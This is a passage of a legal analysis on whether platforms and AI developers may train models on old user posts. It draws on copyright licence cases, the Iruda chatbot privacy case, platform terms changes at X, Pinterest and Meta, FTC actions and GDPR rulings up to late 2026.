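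Judge Sidney Stein looked for the most reasonable reading of the contracts, favouring neither side, as Leval had done. The contracts gave Random House separate permission for book club editions, reprints and Braille, which it would not have needed if "in book form" covered every kind of book. The authors had also crossed out some of the rights on the publisher's printed form, so they evidently didn't mean to grant every right. Random House pointed to a clause about "Xerox and other forms of copying, either now in use or hereafter developed", but Stein limited it to photocopying and similar processes. A court that read Twitter's "now known or later developed" in the same way would limit it to new methods of distributing tweets.

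Stein distinguished *Boosey* and *Bartsch* on several grounds. The licences in those cases were much broader, and a film on video or television is still a film, whereas an e-book that readers can search and annotate is a different medium from print. The film studios had made new works of their own from the material they licensed, while a book publisher presents the author's words. Leval had worried that a rule against licensees would discourage them from adopting new technology. Stein replied that by 2001 start-ups were as likely as established publishers to make technological advances.

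These tests give mixed results for a social network. The verbs in its license are far broader than "in book form", and the company could argue that a model is a new work built from licensed material, as *Fantasia* was. But no Facebook user in 2009 had agreed to an image generator the way Stravinsky had agreed to *Fantasia*. Training a model also differs from displaying a photo much more than an e-book differs from a paperback. Flickr's clause would probably not cover training under either decision, because it limited Yahoo to the purpose of the upload.

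The Rosetta decision has limited weight as precedent because the appeal judges upheld it, in March 2002, only as a refusal of a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the sales until trial. They did not finally decide what the contracts meant, though they saw "some appeal" in the argument that an e-book is simply a form of book, according to Publishers Weekly's *Court Denies RH Appeal Against Rosetta* (2002). All these decisions apply state contract law, mostly New York's. Facebook's 2009 terms and Twitter's 2011 terms specified California law, so a court there could take a different approach.

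Some contracts don't mention later uses. In *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (2001), the United States Supreme Court ruled for six freelance writers who had sold 21 articles to newspapers and a magazine between 1990 and 1993. The publishers then supplied the articles to NEXIS, a searchable database, and in some cases to a company that made CD-ROMs. None of the writers' contracts allowed this. The publishers relied on section 201(c) of the Copyright Act rather than on the contracts or fair use. That section applies when a writer has not expressly transferred any rights, and it lets a publisher reproduce an article only as part of the original issue, a revision of that issue or a later issue in the same series.

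Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Court, held that the databases were none of these because they gave readers each article on its own. Microfilm, by contrast, keeps every page of an issue in its place. Ginsburg compared the database to a 400-page novel that quotes a sonnet in passing, which would not count as a revision of the sonnet. The publishers warned that the ruling would leave gaps in the historical record. The Court replied that this did not justify reducing authors' rights, and that a court need not order the articles' removal. Writers and publishers could agree on payment instead, or Congress could set up a licensing scheme.

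*Tasini* is of little help to the woman with the holiday photo, because she gave the network an express licence, but it matters much more for old journalism. A newspaper that sells its early 1990s archive to an AI developer may not hold the rights to its freelancers' articles. A training dataset also separates articles from their original issue even more thoroughly than NEXIS did. The developer could still argue fair use, a defence the publishers in *Tasini* chose not to raise.

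South Korean courts have decided a new-use dispute about AI data. Woongjin, a Korean company, and its subsidiary Woongjin Bookcen provided works for "Everybody's Corpus", a text collection that the National Institute of Korean Language built for AI training. Bizhankook's *National Institute of Korean Language ‘Corpus’ Project Copyright Lawsuit* reports that the copyright holders won at first instance and on appeal, because the right to publish and distribute e-books did not cover this use. The reasoning resembles Stein's, and would threaten a platform with a narrow licence like Flickr's more than one whose licence lists permitted actions as Facebook's does.

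Facebook can reasonably argue that its old licence covers training on pictures that users took themselves, though I would not call that argument safe to rely on.

 Twitter's case depends on the date of the tweet and on what the company does with the model.

### Scatter Lab and "new service development"

A phrase like "improve the Services" is meant to cover plans that a company hasn't made yet. The most direct test of such a phrase in an AI case came under South Korean privacy law.

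Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, ran two apps called Textat and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love submitted their chats with a romantic interest on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service, and the app estimated how engaged the other person was, according to Verdict. Between February 2020 and January 2021, the company used chats from both apps to develop and run Iruda, a chatbot that posed as a college student in her twenties.

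South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Iruda on about 9.4 billion sentences from around 600,000 users, according to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Verdict reported 9.4 billion conversations, but the regulator was counting sentences. It also found that the company had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in them, and had put about 100 million sentences from women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda chose its replies. Strangers who talked to the chatbot were reading sentences from real private chats. The source of the data became known after Iruda began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers, according to Kim, in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*.

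Scatter Lab said its users had consented. It had listed "new service development" in the privacy policies of both apps, and it treated logging in as agreement. In April 2021 the commission rejected this, holding that users could not anticipate from that phrase that their messages would go into a chatbot like Iruda, so the company had used the data beyond the purpose for which it collected them. The commission added that this kind of use limits people's control over their information and may cause harm they can't predict. Kim similarly criticized Scatter Lab for notifying users without giving them a choice.

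The commission imposed a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million won, for a total of 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), or roughly 170 won (15 cents) per user. The total covered eight violations, so it doesn't show how seriously the commission took the vague clause on its own. Scatter Lab had also collected data from 200,000 children under 14 without their guardians' consent, used information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left. It had posted 1,431 chat sentences on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 22 first names and 34 locations still in them. Jo reported that experts disagreed about the case at the time and that the commission debated it intensely.

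Every chat also involved a second person, and Kim noted that Scatter Lab had not obtained that person's consent. These people were in much the same position as the friend on the beach, because someone else had shared their messages.

A group of users sued Scatter Lab for damages, and the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for them on 12 June 2025. Scatter Lab argued that it had pseudonymised the messages, so nobody could link them to a person without additional information. It also argued that training was scientific research, which would have exempted it from needing consent. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)* reports that the court rejected both defences and found that users had not given clear, meaningful consent.

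Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reports awards of 100,000 to 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) per person. If all 600,000 users received even the lowest award, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won, nearly 600 times what the regulator imposed. The company had appealed by mid-July 2025, and Hogan Lovells still listed the case as under appeal in April 2026.

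The messages in this case were private and often intimate, so the case is of limited use for judging public posts. Nobody who sent one expected strangers to read it, and Iruda repeated some of them to strangers. A public tweet from 2010 carries much less risk of that kind. But the commission objected to the phrase "new service development" because users could learn too little from it about what the company might do, and that objection doesn't depend on the messages being private. A Twitter user in 2014 would have learned no more about chatbots from "Improve the Services". A platform that trains on public posts in a country with similar privacy law would be safer relying on a legal ground other than consent, if the law there offers one.

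## Can a platform change its terms to cover posts already made?

A platform in the United States can usually change its terms for users who learn of the change and keep using the service. The new terms can also cover old posts, since contract law lets someone license in 2026 a photo she took in 2009. She has to agree to the license, but platforms rarely ask for explicit agreement. They announce the new terms and treat continued use as acceptance.

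### Notice, continued use and dormant accounts

Twitter, which renamed itself X in 2023, followed the usual procedure when it changed its terms in 2024. According to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), the company published the new terms on 16 October and put them into force on 15 November. In between, it displayed a banner on its legal pages and a prompt in the app. The prompt linked to X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2024), which said that users would be agreeing to the new terms if they used X on or after 15 November. The image-sharing site Pinterest sent an email before it changed its terms in April 2025, and its *We're updating our Terms of Service and Privacy Policy* (2025) also treated continued use as agreement.

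Suppose the woman with the holiday photo had also posted it on Twitter and hadn't logged in since 2013. She would have seen neither the banner nor the prompt. X promises only to "try to notify" users of important changes, for example by email, and her old address may no longer work. Even under X's own rule, she hasn't accepted the new terms, because she hasn't used the service since the change. X keeps whatever licence she granted when she was active, but the wording it added in 2024 shouldn't bind her.

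X may also close an account for "prolonged inactivity". Under its 2024 terms, the content licence continues after such a closure, and the terms themselves still apply after a user deactivates an account. These clauses can preserve a permission the woman gave, but can't broaden it. A platform that took this limit seriously would sort old posts by the last version of the terms each author had accepted. Neither X's terms nor Pinterest's privacy policy mentions doing so.

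Facebook's December 2009 terms let users vote on any proposed change to the terms that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result bound the company if more than 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88 percent opposed a package of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had around a billion users by then, so turnout fell far below 30 percent and the company adopted the changes.

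### What American courts have required

The best-known American case on notice is about a telephone contract. Joe Douglas signed up for long-distance service with AOL, and Talk America later took over the business. Talk America posted a revised contract on its website that added charges, barred class actions and sent disputes to private arbitration. Douglas said nobody had told him about the changes, and he kept using the service for four years.

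In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Douglas's continued use of the service didn't bind him to the new contract. The judges reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer, and people can't accept an offer they don't know about. Customers have no duty to keep checking a company's website for changes. Douglas paid by automatic charges to his credit card, so he had little reason to visit the site.

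The same court considered a former customer's case in *Stover v. Experian* (2020). Rachel Stover had bought a credit score subscription in 2014 and cancelled it that year. She visited the company's website again in 2018, shortly before suing, and argued that the visit brought her under newer terms that suited her better. The court ruled that a single visit years after the relationship ended, without notice of any change, was not enough to alter the contract. By the same logic, a former Twitter user who follows a link to one of her old tweets hasn't accepted X's current terms.

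Active users are in a weaker position than Douglas or Stover. X's prompt appeared in the app, which is much better notice than a document posted on a website. A court would probably hold that someone who saw the prompt and kept tweeting had agreed to something. Notice by email is less certain to be enough, since courts have disagreed about messages the customer may never have opened.

Even good notice may not be enough when a company adds an entirely new kind of term. In 1992 Bank of America sent customers leaflets with their monthly statements, announcing that disputes over their accounts would go to arbitration. It relied on a clause in the original agreements that let it change the terms. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court held that the clause did not let the bank add a subject that customers had no reason to expect when they signed up. Some other states are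 more permissive.

*Badie* helps people who joined a social network under California law, as Facebook's early users did. They could argue that AI training was as foreign to a 2009 photo-sharing agreement as arbitration was to a credit card agreement. Facebook could answer that its terms always covered the use of people's pictures, so a broader licence changes terms on a subject already in the agreement. I think the users have the stronger argument when the new clause names AI training, but no court is bound to extend a ruling about arbitration to a copyright licence.

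Courts have been especially wary of changes that apply retroactively. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a customer sued the video rental chain for passing her film choices to Facebook. Blockbuster's terms required arbitration, but they also let the company change them whenever it liked. A federal court in Texas refused to enforce the arbitration clause. Nothing in the terms stopped Blockbuster from changing the clause and applying the new version to disputes that had already arisen, so in the court's view the company hadn't really promised anything.

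The court in *Harris* refused to enforce the clause because Blockbuster had the power to make a retroactive change, even though it had not made one. This gives companies a reason to promise that their changes won't be retroactive. X's 2024 terms include that promise, and they require most users to bring disputes in Texas courts, including the federal district court that decided *Harris*.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

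Few people will sue over one photo, and X's terms make suing less attractive by capping the company's liability at $100 for anyone who hasn't paid it more than that. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a user to sue.

The FTC's first case about a changed privacy policy involved Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. Gateway had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting marketers this information, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children. It then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to data it had already collected. The FTC alleged that the company had broken its promise, and that applying the new policy to old data was unfair in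 itself.

Gateway settled in 2004. It gave up the $4,608 it had made from the rentals and agreed not to share the earlier data unless customers opted in by giving express consent. The consent requirement mattered more than the small payment because Gateway could no longer rely on notice and continued use to cover old data.

The FTC used similar reasoning against Facebook in 2011. In December 2009 Facebook had made some profile information public even though users had restricted who could see it. The FTC alleged that Facebook had applied the change to existing information without informed consent. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company, for changing its policy so that it could share existing customers' data with a wider range of businesses than their original policy allowed.

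In February 2024 FTC staff extended the argument to AI in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. They warned that a company might break the law if it began using people's data to train AI and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The FTC announced no case against a company for such a change in 2024 or 2025. It is less clear whether any of its 2026 cases concerns one.

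The warning is a staff statement and the earlier cases ended in settlements, so neither has the force of a court ruling. The companies in those cases had also made fairly specific commitments. Gateway, for example, said it would not rent out data and then did. Twitter never told users in 2010 that it would not train AI on their tweets, so deception would be harder to prove. The FTC would have to argue that users reasonably understood the old terms to exclude AI training, or that the change was unfair regardless of what the company had promised.

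### Pinterest's clause and X's clause

Under the version of Pinterest's *Privacy Policy* that took effect on 30 April 2025, Pinterest uses information to train and improve its technology, including machine learning models, "regardless of when Pins were posted". A Pin is an image or video that a user saves or uploads. The site dates from 2010, so this unusually direct clause covers posts up to about fifteen years old. Pinterest gives the example of a tool that learned to recognise body types from images in Pins.

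The clause is in the privacy policy, which affects its legal role. Pinterest's email told users that by staying they confirmed they had "agreed to" the new terms of service and "reviewed" the privacy policy. Reviewing the policy is not the same as consenting to it. Pinterest was mainly announcing what it did with people's data, and it would still have to rely on the licence in its terms of service for copyright permission. The email mentioned more information about how the company trains its models but didn't mention old Pins, so users had to open the policy to learn that it covered them.

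Dupré reports in *Pinterest Changes User Terms So It Can Train AI on User Data* that a company spokesperson said the new clause only put existing practice in writing. Pinterest said it had not changed how it trained Canvas, its image generator. Training was on by default, but the company said users could opt out in their settings. It also said it did not train on data from minors.

The reply is a reasonable defence against the charge of a sudden change, but it raises the question of whether the older terms allowed the training. Either they did, and Pinterest didn't need the new clause, or the company had been training without permission, and a clause added in 2025 can't authorize that earlier training.

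Pinterest may also have loosened its promises about policy changes. In a policy dated 16 December 2022, which may have applied only in some regions, Pinterest (2022) said that for significant changes it might give more prominent notice "or get your consent, as required by law". The 2025 policy mentions only the notice. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Pinterest scheduled a new privacy policy for 12 November 2026, so the 2025 wording may be out of date by now.

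The licence in X's November 2024 terms lets the company use users' posts "for any purpose", including "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models, whether generative or another type". X can also give posts to other companies to improve the service, which Twitter's older terms did not allow. Users receive access to the service but no other payment. Morris (2024) reported in *Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models* that a separate change to the privacy policy allowed outside recipients of user data to train their own models unless the user opted out.

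Social Media Today identified the sentence on AI in the licence as the main change to the terms. X's own summary described the AI wording as a clarification and placed it in the privacy policy, so a user who read only the summary would not have learned that the licence had changed too. X might use Pinterest's defence and say that the old right to "improve the Services" already covered training. But a court deciding whether users had fair notice could well hold the summary's omission against X.

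X's promise that changes "will not be retroactive" is hard to reconcile with training on old tweets under the new licence. On the most natural reading, a tweet from 2010 stays under the terms its author accepted at the time. X could argue for a narrower reading, in which the 2024 terms don't make earlier conduct lawful but do apply to everything on the site from 15 November. It could add that users grant the licence by "submitting, posting or displaying" content, and that people who leave old tweets on their profiles are still displaying them.

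The argument about displaying might succeed for an active user who could have deleted her tweets, but it fails for someone who left in 2013 and did nothing after the terms changed. Even for active users, a court has good reason to read the promise in their favour, because X wrote it and chose not to explain it. Pinterest's clause clearly covers old posts, but it appears in a document that users were only supposed to have reviewed.

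### Meta's commercial terms of 2026

In October 2026 Meta went further and proposed terms that covered its business customers' own websites as well as what they posted on its platforms. Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, wrote that the terms applied to any business using Meta's products, including one that had never bought an advertisement but ran a Facebook page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel. The March 2024 commercial terms, which were then in force, had no clause about crawling.

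The new clause allowed Meta to crawl any website associated with a business's products or services and to create "test credentials" for access. Meta could use "any content" from these sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" and maintain its products. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) quotes the full wording and notes that Meta's terms count "AI at Meta" among its products. A business that disagreed had to stop using Meta's products for commercial purposes. The clause had no date limit, so a newspaper with a Facebook page would have opened its whole online archive to Meta, including articles published long before Facebook existed.

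On 15 October, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported on the terms after asking three legal experts to read them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought the terms clearly gave Meta permission to train AI on news publishers' content, and perhaps to compete with the publishers. He also thought the "test credentials" would let Meta sign up as a fake user to get past a registration page. Matt Topic, a media lawyer, was unsure whether a court would enforce the clause but advised publishers to assume it would. Benjamin Sobel of the University of Wisconsin compared the arrangement to tying, in which a company makes customers accept one thing to get another.

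The experts added that whether training on the content was legal would still depend partly on fair use. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw the clause as Meta's protection in case that defence failed. That seems right, because a company with a licence doesn't need fair use. But, as in *Tasini*, a newspaper may not hold the rights to its freelancers' articles, so the clause would have given Meta less than its wording suggests.

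Meta denied planning anything new. It said it had combined crawling rules from several older documents, and that website owners could still use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. Andy Stone, the company's communications chief, wrote on 16 October that the update was meant to get accurate information about products for sale on other websites and was "not about scraping news sites" (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*). That may well have been Meta's purpose, but the clause didn't limit the company to it.

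Meta revised the text the same day. It removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products" (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). Legal experts still read the revised terms as allowing broad scraping that might override robots.txt (Heer, 2026, *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*). The word "develop" also stayed (Manic, 2026, *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*). Since developing an AI advertising tool normally involves training a model, the limit on products probably mattered more than the missing word.

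On 23 October Meta moved the starting date from 30 October to 20 November. *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's British preview page still showed the old date that evening. Five days later a Norwegian court suspended the terms in Norway at the request of 180 media companies, and Stone promised to consult publishers before any change. On 30 October the UK's competition authority began investigating whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. A Brazilian court also blocked the terms, and two US senators, one from each party, asked Meta to withdraw them.

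On 5 November Meta took down the proposed text and confirmed that it had paused the changes indefinitely. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) credits the *Los Angeles Times* with first reporting the pause two days earlier. Publishers won the pause within three weeks, with help from trade associations, lawyers and regulators. The woman with the holiday photo has no comparable support, and the pause did nothing for ordinary users, whose public posts Meta was already using for training.

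While the update is paused, Meta's existing advertising terms remain in force. Southern (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that these terms already let the company crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. A newspaper that buys Facebook advertisements under them may therefore have given Meta much of the permission that publishers fought in October.

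## Does European privacy law allow training on old posts without consent?

The GDPR can allow a company to train AI on old public posts without consent. The legal test considers, among other things, what people could reasonably have expected, and hardly anyone who posted a photo in 2009 expected image generators. A German court nevertheless let Meta train on old public Facebook and Instagram posts in 2025. That ruling was preliminary and privacy groups dispute it, but EU governments now want to add a similar rule to the law.

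Suppose the woman in the holiday photo and her friend both live in Germany. The photo is personal data about each of them, since it shows their faces and the caption gives his first name and the town. The licence she gave the network doesn't change this, and neither does the date of the post. The GDPR has applied only since 2018, but anyone who trains on the photo now is using personal data while the law applies. The law protects only living people, so if the woman has died, only her friend has rights under it.

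### Is training compatible with the original purpose?

Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in an incompatible way. The EU's 1995 privacy directive already contained this rule, so companies running social networks in Europe in 2009 knew about it. A new purpose can be compatible with the original one. Unless the person consents or a law permits the new use, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the company to assess compatibility by considering the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and any safeguards, such as pseudonymisation.

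If the network trained a commercial image generator on the photo, the link between the two purposes would be weak, since letting friends see a beach picture has little to do with producing new pictures for paying customers. The context also counts against the network, because the woman was using a social service, not contributing to a product. The nature of the data is less of a problem. The law protects biometric data more strictly, but a photo of a face falls into that category only when software processes it to identify someone. The consequences for the two people are probably minor, and the network could reduce them by blurring the faces and deleting the caption. Even so, the use looks incompatible, because these safeguards would reduce the harm without connecting the new purpose to the original one. Training a filter to detect fake profiles would more likely be compatible, since the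 filter would protect the service she joined.

The test is poorly suited to outside developers. A developer who scrapes the photo in 2026 collects it for training from the start, so it can say that its purpose never changed. The network faces an obstacle that the developer avoids, even though the network has a relationship with the woman and the developer does not. The developer still needs its own legal ground, and in practice both kinds of company have usually claimed legitimate interest.

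### Legitimate interest in three steps

Under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, a use based on legitimate interest must be necessary for that interest, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned must not override it. Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead in checking whether they meet this test. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews its dealings with AI developers from 2021 to 2025, describes how companies identify the interest, assess whether the processing is necessary for it, and balance it against the rights of the people affected, particularly children.

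Companies rarely fail the requirement to have a legitimate interest. In October 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors. It held that a purely commercial interest can qualify as long as it is not contrary to law. Building an image generator to make money would therefore meet this requirement.

Necessity is harder to prove. The company must show that it couldn't reasonably achieve its aim just as well in a way that intrudes less on people's privacy. In the tennis case, the judges pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A network could ask its active users about their old photos, though it couldn't ask everyone who appears in them. It could also blur faces, or train only on pictures whose owners have agreed. Whether these alternatives would work just as well is a technical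 question, and the company knows far more about that than anyone who might challenge it.

The balancing test takes into account what people could reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection", according to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the GDPR. The network collected the photo in 2009, when nobody expected this use. A scraper could argue that it collected the photo in 2026, by which time most people had heard of AI training. The woman's expectations would then depend on who copied her picture and when. The argument also fails to account for the friend, who may not know that the photo is online.

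People's expectations can be an important factor in whether a use of their data is lawful. They are only one factor, though, so an unexpected use isn't automatically unlawful. In a 2023 case about the German competition order that had faulted Facebook for collecting data from other sites and apps, the Court of Justice held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. Opponents of AI training rely heavily on this ruling. They argue that people who didn't have to expect advertising had even less reason to expect their posts to be used to train a chatbot.

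### What Europe's regulators agreed in 2024

National privacy regulators apply the same GDPR and sometimes reach different results. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, for a common position on AI models. According to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, this was the DPC's first request for such an opinion. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

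The Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid ground both for developing an AI model and for using it. The interest must be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The Board's examples were a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud. To show necessity, a developer has to consider whether it could build the model with less personal data or none. On balancing that interest against people's rights, the Board warned that indiscriminate mass collection can make people feel watched and discourage them from speaking freely.

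Its guidance on expectations is the most relevant to old posts. The Board noted that people may not understand how companies might use their data because AI is complicated, and that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself make people expect it. Regulators should consider whether the data were public, the person's relationship with the company, the type of service, the site's privacy settings, and how the model might be used later. They should also ask whether people know their data are online at all. The woman probably knows but her friend may not, so his case is stronger than hers on this factor.

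A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can try to pass it by adding safeguards. The Board's examples include replacing personal details with invented ones, waiting between collecting the data and using them, and letting anyone object without giving a reason. For scraped data, they include skipping certain websites and limiting collection by time period. A developer could use a time limit to exclude posts written before a certain date, but the Board only suggested such limits and proposed no cut-off year.

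The Board's opinion does not cover the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which matters for old content. It therefore gives regulators no common answer on whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a network originally collected a photo. The opinion also leaves out special category data, such as information about health, religion or sexual life, which old posts often contain. Regulators decide both questions case by case, as did the court that heard the dispute over Meta.

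### Meta's plan and the Cologne ruling

In May 2024 Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts, photos and captions. It relied on legitimate interest and offered a form for objections. noyb, an Austrian privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the DPC's request. After the Board published its opinion, Meta tried again, announcing in April 2025 that from 27 May it would train on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with its chatbot.

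On 21 May the DPC listed what Meta had improved since the first attempt. Meta had made its notices clearer and sent them earlier, made the objection form easier to use, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's outputs. The DPC let the training begin without declaring the plan lawful, and asked Meta to report by October on how well the measures worked.

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. On 23 May, a day after the hearing, the court refused (case 15 UKl 2/25). It agreed with Meta on every step of the legitimate interest test.

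On necessity, the judges found that Meta had no equally effective option that intruded less. Training requires very large amounts of data, and they thought nobody could anonymise so much material reliably and completely. noyb objected that other developers, such as OpenAI and the French company Mistral, had built better models without access to Facebook's archive. It also argued that if even a tenth of Meta's users agreed to training, their posts would be enough to teach a model European languages. Necessity depends heavily on how precisely one describes the aim. If Meta needs a competent chatbot, its competitors show that old Facebook posts are not essential. Meta said it wanted models that understand European languages, humour and local references, and few other sources cover those as well. Even that aim doesn't obviously require posts from 2009 when people have written so many since, and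 it would be reasonable to make Meta show what the older ones add.

The court reasoned that people who posted after Meta announced its plan in mid-2024 had to expect training, but it did not assume the same of people who had posted earlier. It still found that Meta's interest outweighed theirs. The posts were already public, and search engines could find them. Meta removed details such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. It had also told users about the plan, and anyone could object or make their posts private.

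So the court allowed old posts to be used for training, even though it accepted that people had not expected this. It treated the chance to object as a substitute for that expectation. This is fair to a woman who still checks her account, but not to someone who never saw the notice, or to the friend, who can't make her photo private.

The GDPR prohibits using special category data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. There is an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and the court applied it to users who revealed something sensitive in their own public posts. The exception doesn't fit sensitive information that people post about others. For example, if the caption on the holiday photo had mentioned that the friend was recovering from cancer, the friend would not have made that information public himself.

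For people like him, the court read the prohibition as applying only once they asked Meta to remove the data, because Meta was not looking for sensitive facts about anyone. The judges borrowed this idea from a Court of Justice ruling on search engines, whose operators also handle sensitive pages without knowing what is in them. The analogy is imperfect because a person can search for his own name online but has no comparable way to find out what is in a training dataset, so he would have to object to the use of a caption he has never read.

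When a post is old, it may be unclear whether even the account holder "manifestly made public" the information in it. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person must have chosen, with full knowledge, to open the information to an unlimited number of people. A company that wants to rely on this exception for old data should know whether the user or the platform chose the setting, because Facebook itself made some restricted profile information public in 2009.

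The consumer association also invoked the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. Meta was putting posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set. The court held that combining data means linking information about the same person across services, which Meta was not doing. It acknowledged that it had no time to consult the European Commission, which enforces the act.

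All these findings carry limited weight because they come from an injunction procedure, in which the judges examined the law only briefly and nobody could appeal to a higher court. A full trial could end differently, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling. The consumer association said afterwards that it still doubted the training was lawful, especially where it involved sensitive data. In an earlier warning letter, noyb argued that Meta should ask for consent, and that a company can't honour people's rights to correct or erase data once it has published a model for anyone to download.

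Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who is responsible for Meta's German office, also had doubts. He had opened an urgent procedure that could have barred Meta from using Germans' data for up to three months. He dropped it on the day the training began, saying that a ban in Germany alone was the wrong way to settle a disagreement among European regulators. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig also refused to grant SOMI, a Dutch foundation, an injunction against Meta, because the case was not urgent. The ruling therefore adds little to the debate over old posts.

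### X, Grok and private messages

The DPC was tougher on X, which had used public posts to train its chatbot Grok. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this, the first time it had used its power to do so. One complaint was that X had started before all users could opt out. X agreed to suspend its use of the European posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and the case ended in September when X agreed to make the suspension permanent. Those dates refer to when X processed the posts, so the agreement could cover a tweet from 2010. Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether legitimate interest covered the training. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had a lawful ground for training Grok on public posts and had told users enough about it.

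More often, the DPC works without formal cases. In its September 2026 review, it described its supervision as voluntary for companies and compared it to a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which it tries to influence a product before launch. In April 2026 one of its commissioners said that the DPC could check whether developers were applying the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). This approach is quick, and it got Meta to improve its objection form. It also means that regulators and companies settle many questions about old posts in private, without a decision that the people in the posts could challenge.

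On 4 December 2026 the DPC announced the result of one such discussion. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that they would obtain through AI agents, programs that users can connect to their email and messaging accounts. The DPC (2026) said that training on private communications is "not compliant with the GDPR" and called it a serious intrusion on both users and non-users. The companies promised not to train on these messages. Some also promised not to train on special category data, though talks on that continue.

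The reference to non-users matters for old material because an agent connected to an inbox could read fifteen years of messages from people who have never heard of it. If the woman had emailed the beach photo to her friend in 2009, training on the email would be unlawful in the DPC's view. If she had posted the same photo publicly that day, the DPC's advice to her now would be to look for the opt-out. The treatment differs because of who could see the photo, since she didn't expect AI training in either case. A court could disagree with the DPC's reading of the law, but a company that ignored it would risk a formal investigation.

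### A clause written for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to mention AI training explicitly, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The amendment is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament has yet to adopt one.

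The Commission's clause, Article 88c, covered personal data that a company needed to develop or operate an AI system or model. It would have allowed such processing "for legitimate interests", "where appropriate", unless another law required consent or the person's own interests prevailed, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The company would have had to use as little data as possible, be more open about what it was doing, and give people an "unconditional right to object".

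That last phrase would have strengthened the current law. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people who object to a use of their data based on legitimate interest must give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. Under Article 88c, the friend would not have had to explain why he didn't want to be in a training set.

Cyprus, which chaired the Council of the EU in early 2026, dropped the clause. The Council's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 17 April, gives the reasons. Privacy regulators had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, so the new provision "does not bring any added value or further legal certainty for controllers". A rule for a single technology would also depart from the GDPR's practice of applying the same principles to all technologies.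 Singling out one legal ground might suggest that it ranked above the others. Several governments had also worried that an unconditional right to object would be technically difficult to implement in AI systems.

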